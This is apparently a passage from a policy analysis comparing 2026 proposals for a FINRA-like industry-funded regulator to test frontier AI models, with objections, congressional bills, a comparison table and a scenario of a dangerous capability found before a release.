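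These powers are based on federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can review its penalties. Congress expanded the SEC's control over the industry's self-regulatory bodies in 1975 after finding gaps in how they regulated the industry, and the SEC has increasingly directed their work since then, according to the Cato Institute.

### The plans from Hassabis and Bessent

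Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body on 14 July 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls having already proposed one in April, and Google published its own version in June.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that companies at first voluntarily share their models with an oversight body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Most of its money would probably come from industry, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not specify who would choose them.

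Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), links the plan to companies' complaints about improvised government decisions such as the June export controls on Anthropic. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and it was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would use and exactly what role the SEC would have. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says that under the Treasury's plan the body would report to a Treasury official instead.

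The planners had a legal reason to choose the SEC, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), because no other federal agency has a law that expressly lets it hand some of its powers to an industry's own regulator. But the SEC's authority concerns the securities industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could make AI developers join such a body.

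Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but the order had stalled by August, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports.

### Objections to an industry-funded regulator

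In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body like FINRA could work, but only if its designers settle some difficult questions first. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three compare developers who fund their own evaluators to banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

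They also identify a problem that FINRA has never had. Testing a frontier model, unlike examining a brokerage, might produce military secrets. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies became too closely involved, the body could become an extension of them without their legal safeguards, but if they stayed away, dangerous abilities might go unexamined.

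The proposals also raise questions about trust, access and measurement. Foreign governments may not accept standards from a US body funded by US companies, and a public worried about jobs and privacy may not trust a body that ignores those subjects. Developers currently decide what outsiders may test in each release. Even with full access, testers lack settled methods, and a certificate may soon be out of date if the developer keeps changing the model.

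Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three tasks from the start: defining what counts as safe, building testing tools and carrying out evaluations. AI companies could pay for shared tools but not for the definitions. Lord Cullen made a similar argument about railway standards after the Ladbroke Grove crash.

FINRA's record gives critics more evidence. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

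One of FINRA's main protections, the rule that public members of its board must outnumber industry members, may also soon weaken. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry hold a majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC had imposed the public majority on FINRA's predecessor after an enforcement case in 1996.

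Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a small role for self-regulation but not as a replacement for public oversight. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), he worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models are not at the frontier, but a start-up that reached it would have to pass tests its larger rivals had helped design.

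The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution by enforcing federal law without properly appointed officers. If courts agreed, Congress might have to give the president a role in choosing the AI oversight body's leaders, which would remove much of the political independence its supporters want.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters argue that ordinary regulation is too slow, and the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. A Lawfare article from April argues that AI risk is a collective action problem because competition discourages each company from taking precautions alone. It concludes that the companies need binding rules that apply to all of them, which they could write themselves under government supervision.

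This proposal also has a better chance politically than a licensing agency, because it has the support of Microsoft's chief executive and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks generally opposes technology regulation but preferred this idea to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants independent audits of whether companies comply and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

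Industry funding would pay for large-scale testing, which the federal centre's budget is far too small to cover. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that industry fees make regulators lenient, but that finding may not apply to AI. FINRA has thousands of member firms and can survive losing any one of them. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI regulator's budget, any of them could threaten to leave and cut that budget by 20%. A law making payment compulsory would remove this threat, but the voluntary stage in Hassabis's plan would not.

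Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any federal AI regulator would work for the president, so he prefers a private standards board with outside auditors. His model is the international accounting board. A committee of securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. However, accountants reformed the board only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, so his example depends on pressure from a government regulator.

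### The position in Congress

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Senate majority leader John Thune said in September that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

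A House bill from Representative Ted Lieu would involve yet another agency, the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would separate the power to stop a model from the work of testing it, so the department would have to rely on someone else's findings or hire its own testers.

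### The designs compared

| Proposal | Host | Host's other goals | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who pays | Who can suppress a finding | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Commerce | Exports, industrial growth | President appoints with Senate consent and could probably dismiss | Sponsors' summary silent | Sponsors' summary silent | The office, but with a presumption of approval |
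| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce | Exports, industrial growth | Commerce Secretary appoints; DLA Piper's summary silent on dismissal | Developers hire the auditors; summary silent on the centre | Summary silent | No stated power; the government can sue for penalties |
| House Science text | NIST, in Commerce | Industrial competitiveness | Commerce Secretary appoints; silent on dismissal | Congress | The director; developers, for information they supplied | Nobody but the developer |
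| OpenAI's blueprint | Commerce or another department | Depends on the department | Silent | Congress | Silent on the centre; developers must publish findings | Nobody but the developer |
| S. 2938 | Energy | Data-centre sites, AI research, nuclear power | Silent; the Energy Secretary runs the programme | Silent | The Energy Secretary, since no clause requires publication | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
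| ControlAI's plan | None | None | President appoints with Senate consent; silent on dismissal | Possibly developers, through fees | Silent | The AI Security Board |
| Hassabis's framework | None; a private body under federal oversight | Its funders' commercial interests | Silent | Mostly developers | Silent | At first only the developer; later the body |
| Bessent's plan | A body under the SEC, or under the Treasury in Gadinis's account | The SEC also helps companies raise capital | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

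The proposals are most often silent about who could suppress a finding.

### A dangerous finding ten days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March, testers find that the model can break into a water utility's control system without human help. The company thinks its filters will stop customers from using this ability and wants to launch on time.

Under the House Science text, the centre would have the model only because the company had agreed to share it. The director could send the finding to the National Security Council the same day, without asking NIST or Commerce. But the director could not delay the launch, and the bill might hinder officials who could. The company could argue that results from a model it supplied count as its own information, which nobody may publish without its consent or use to regulate the release. The text does not settle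 this, nor does it cover what happens if the Commerce Secretary tells the director to keep quiet. The model would come out on 20 March unless someone persuaded the company to wait.

The commission proposed by ControlAI could stop a company from launching an AI model. The company would already have needed a licence to train the model and would have filed a shutdown plan, which the AI Security Board could order it to use. The proposal doesn't say who appoints the board, how fast it must decide, whether the company can appeal or whether its findings would be public. If the company complained to the White House, the president could probably dismiss the commissioners, but he would have to do so publicly, whereas a Commerce Secretary could restrain a NIST official with a private phone call.

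Under Hassabis's framework, the testers might have had the model for twenty days by 10 March. In the voluntary stage, they could only ask the company to wait. In the compulsory stage, the model would fail, and the company could not deploy it in the United States until it passed. The framework does not specify who would enforce this, whether the body would publish its reasons or whether rival developers would have seats on the board. Rivals might welcome a competitor's delay, or they might vote for leniency because their own models would be tested next. If the body followed FINRA's procedures, the company could ask the SEC to review the decision. The president can now probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners too.
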